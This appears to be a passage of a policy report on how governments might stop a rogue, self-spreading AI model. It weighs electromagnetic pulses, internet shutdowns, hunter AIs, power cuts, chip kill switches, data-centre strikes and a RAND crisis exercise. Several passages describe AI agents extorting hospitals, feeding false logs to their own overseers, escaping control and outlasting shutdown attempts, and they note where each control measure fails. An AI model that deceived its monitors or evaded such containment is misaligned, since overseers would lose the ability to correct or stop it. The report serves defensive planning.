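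*voltage = field strength × length of wire*

The pulse's electric field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long would pick up about 500 volts, which can destroy a small component. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment attached to long cables is at greater risk. A slower part of the pulse can also wreck the power grid.

Above a certain size, a larger weapon barely strengthens the pulse, because the field levels off near 50,000 volts per metre. A higher explosion affects more ground but produces a weaker field. To produce the peak field, the weapon has to explode less than about 100 km up. From about that height the pulse can cover more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of 180 km. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength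 would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the air needs an unknown amount of time to recover between pulses.

The plan would work only if four assumptions held, and Vermeer doubts each of them:

1. The pulse would damage enough equipment. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field inside to a tenth, so the 500 volts in the example would become 50. Large data centres may be built in ways that give them good shielding, and many devices have some protection against static electricity.
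2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them. It has several thousand warheads, so the number matters less than whether they and their missiles would work for this purpose. A list of data centres looks manageable, but the whole world does not.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. If the AI could restore itself from backups or shielded machines, people would have crippled the power and communications they needed to fight it.
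4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate. To them, the launch would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

Historical evidence on the first assumption is limited. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific. In Hawaii, some 1,450 km away, its electromagnetic pulse put out about 300 streetlights, but most electrical equipment kept working. However, the field there was far below its peak, and 1962 electronics are a poor guide to how a modern data centre would respond. As Vermeer says, settling the question would require exploding another bomb.

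Even if all four assumptions held, the pulse would stop only the instances running in the areas it covered, and it would not reliably delete any copies. A portable drive in a drawer is among the things most likely to survive because it has no long wires attached, and its owner could load the model again on any working machine. People in the affected areas could lose electricity for months, and with it running water, refrigeration and most hospital care. A great many would die even if no other country fired back. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that officials who know which sites are running the model would do better to cut the power there.

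### Disconnecting the internet

A spreading model uses the internet to reach new machines and pass messages between its copies. Vermeer looks at three ways to cut off its internet access.

The first option is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use a system called the Border Gateway Protocol to exchange lists of the addresses each can reach. A small group of very large "Tier 1" networks connects the rest. If they all withdrew their lists at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all the companies that run these networks, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable model might also find its own routes through smaller networks and machines it already controlled.

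The domain name system looks easier to attack. It translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If every root server went down, other servers would keep working from stored records for a while, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day. However, people need the names far more than software does. A model that had saved a list of numerical addresses could keep operating, while the people trying to stop it would lose access to their email.

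Cutting physical connections would be harder for a model to get round. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents. Much of the traffic passes through a few places, including Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London, São Paulo and Ashburn in Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. But connections within countries, satellites and the private cables of large technology companies would remain, and he considers a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale.

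Model size does matter here. Suppose the surviving connections were so crowded that each copy got only 1 Mbit/s. Sending a 1 TB model would then take about three months, and a 10 TB model two and a half years. A 2,000-byte message, enough for several hundred words of instructions, would still take less than 0.02 seconds. A partial shutdown could therefore almost stop a large model from spreading between regions, but it would hardly interfere with copies already in place and working together. It also wouldn't stop a model from spreading inside a data centre, where the machines have their own fast network.

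Disconnection wouldn't delete any copies either. They would all remain on their disks, and those on powered machines could keep running. But a shutdown could give clean-up teams more time. If copies had been doubling every three days, a month without any spread would prevent roughly a thousandfold increase. The teams would have to work without the internet, though, and most computers also receive their security updates through it. If they left infected machines running, the spread would resume once the connections were restored.

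Shutting down the internet would harm everybody. Banks, factories, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all depend on it, and Vermeer expects massive economic damage from an unprepared shutdown. People would also die, for instance because ambulances went to the wrong place or pharmacies could not get supplies. A shutdown of a few days, with paper procedures and separate emergency networks ready, would do much less harm than one lasting months.

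### Releasing a program to fight the model

Vermeer's third option is to build specialised AI tools and let them loose on the same machines. He discusses two kinds.

"Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the dangerous model. They would need to break into systems well and alter themselves as the model fought back. Ideally they would also have an off switch, because without one people might still have to deal with the vermin after the crisis, but the model might find the switch and use it first. Vermin could slow or stop running instances of the model, but they would not delete its weights. They would also slow every other program on the computers they infected, which might include a hospital's records system.

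A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines, find the model and remove it. This is the only one of Vermeer's three options designed to delete copies, including some nobody knew about. It could not reach drives disconnected from the network, and it would have trouble recognising encrypted or heavily altered copies. It might clear most online machines, but it could not confirm that every copy was gone.

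The main danger is losing control of the hunter. It would need considerable independence to outwit a capable rogue model on unfamiliar machines, but it would also have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter's makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue model would have to find computing power wherever it could. That advantage might make up for the restrictions people placed on the hunter, but it is hard to be confident because nobody has built one or tested it against a capable model.

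Within about a week of the Blaster worm starting to spread among Windows computers in August 2003, somebody released a much simpler hunter than an AI, a second worm called Welchia that got in through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix, and was programmed to remove itself the following year. It cleaned some computers, but its constant search for more flooded networks and disrupted Air Canada's check-in. Blaster went on circulating for years. Welchia caused these problems while following its instructions, and an AI hunter would carry the added risk that it could depart from its own.

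If a hunter worked, it would probably kill fewer people than an internet shutdown or a pulse. Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more promising than the other options, though still highly speculative. He suggests using hunters first, disconnecting networks to keep the model from spreading again, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. Hunters travel over the same connections as the model, so an early shutdown would strand them, while a late one would let the model return to machines they had already cleaned. Authorities might do better to isolate one region at a time with the hunters already inside.

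### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the US had a quick, lawful way to cut the electricity to a model at a known address.

In one scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a leading model for hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments from them. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The company that made the original model has no control over the adapted version. If nobody acts voluntarily, the government would realistically need a court order to shut down the site.

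Disconnecting the site from the grid is only a weak fallback. Data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building, and an agent that moved to another site before they acted would escape. Colgan and colleagues therefore put a power cut last on their list of six responses, after steps such as revoking the agent's passwords and ordering network companies to disconnect it. A successful power cut would stop the instances in one building, along with everything else running there, but the weights would still be on the disks when the power came back.

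National governments disagree about whether they need such powers. In September 2026 the British government rejected a proposed last-resort shutdown power, and its Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still get it or develop it elsewhere (BBC, relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This is right about a model that has spread around the world, but not about one running only in a British data centre. Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

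A switch built into AI chips could in principle shut them down in many countries at once. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. If the authorities stopped renewing licences, the chips would stop working, and nobody would need to find or blow up the buildings that house them. But manufacturers would have to install the mechanism years before the emergency, and it would not affect chips already sold without it. Hospitals and banks that relied on the licensed chips would also lose the use of them. The stored weights would survive and could be run on any chip that still worked.

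### Sabotage and strikes

Governments could also attack the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will do this, or threaten to, if a rival seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the world. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The paper describes a series of increasingly severe attacks. Spies would first find out what a rival was doing. Hackers, or insiders acting under threat, could then secretly tamper with the rival's training data or model weights so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a government could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, followed by missile strikes. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets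 unrelated to AI. The paper argues that missile strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks should be enough.

Training is vulnerable to sabotage because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips for months. This gives an attacker time to find the site, and the rival can't easily hide or defend it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it.

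Once training is over, the attacker's advantage largely disappears. The weights fit on a few drives, and a small cluster anywhere can run them. Even an unfinished model may survive if its developer has a recent checkpoint in another city. The authors themselves warn that an AI released from control could copy itself to scattered data centres, after which there "may be no wrestling back control." Stealing a rival's weights, which they list as an act of covert sabotage, would create more copies.

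A strike on a data centre can permanently destroy the files stored there, but not copies kept at other sites. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. About six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data held "exclusively" in one of its three UAE zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The damage had also effectively taken its Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss of customers' data as permanent. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026), and those with a copy elsewhere still had their data. Amazon needed months to establish what it had lost. An attacker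 trying to destroy a model would know even less, and could not tell from the damage whether the owner had kept a backup in another region, such as Europe.

A strike could therefore stop the instances at one site and delete any copies that existed only there. It could also destroy the chips needed to train another model, which neither disconnection nor a hunter would do. This would delay the owner from remaking the model until they bought or rented more chips. A strike on a remote building might kill few people, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities. But if the country under attack responded with war, an enormous number of people could die. Secret sabotage would be less likely to kill anyone, but if the owner didn't notice it for a long time, they might keep using the damaged model.

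### Rehearsing the crisis

RAND has also tested how officials might handle such an emergency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each lasted about two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who took the parts of senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players had to agree on advice for the president in two rounds:

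1. A huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, investigators confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, are taking over factories and do not communicate with anyone.

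In the first round, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and a wrong guess might have started a war with the country whose help they needed most. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

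By the second round, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted to shut down infected machines but had no list of the most vulnerable systems, no quick way to work with the companies that owned them, and little idea how a shutdown would affect the public. They also had no way to attack the agents. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so the government might not even be able to give orders safely.

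Smith and colleagues used these discussions to list what to prepare in advance, including secure communications, a team that can quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for such emergencies. The players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that they would smash equipment the country would need for its recovery.

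The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The second round began with the agents already everywhere, so the players' feeling of helplessness is unsurprising. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, compared with only 6 of the 39 in the other three runs, where most were analysts. In his study of the technical options, Vermeer agrees that governments need to plan together before a crisis, but he also wrote the exercise report with three others, so this is not independent support.

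Advance planning could make some of the measures less dangerous. If the United States had agreed with other nuclear powers on how to announce a pulse, they would be less likely to mistake it for an attack. Internet companies in many countries could rehearse a disconnection that kept emergency services online. Governments would also have to decide on their goal. Some players wanted to capture and study versions of the rogue AI, which would help investigators find its weaknesses and trace its origin. However, a government would then be keeping a copy of the model while asking every other country to destroy theirs.
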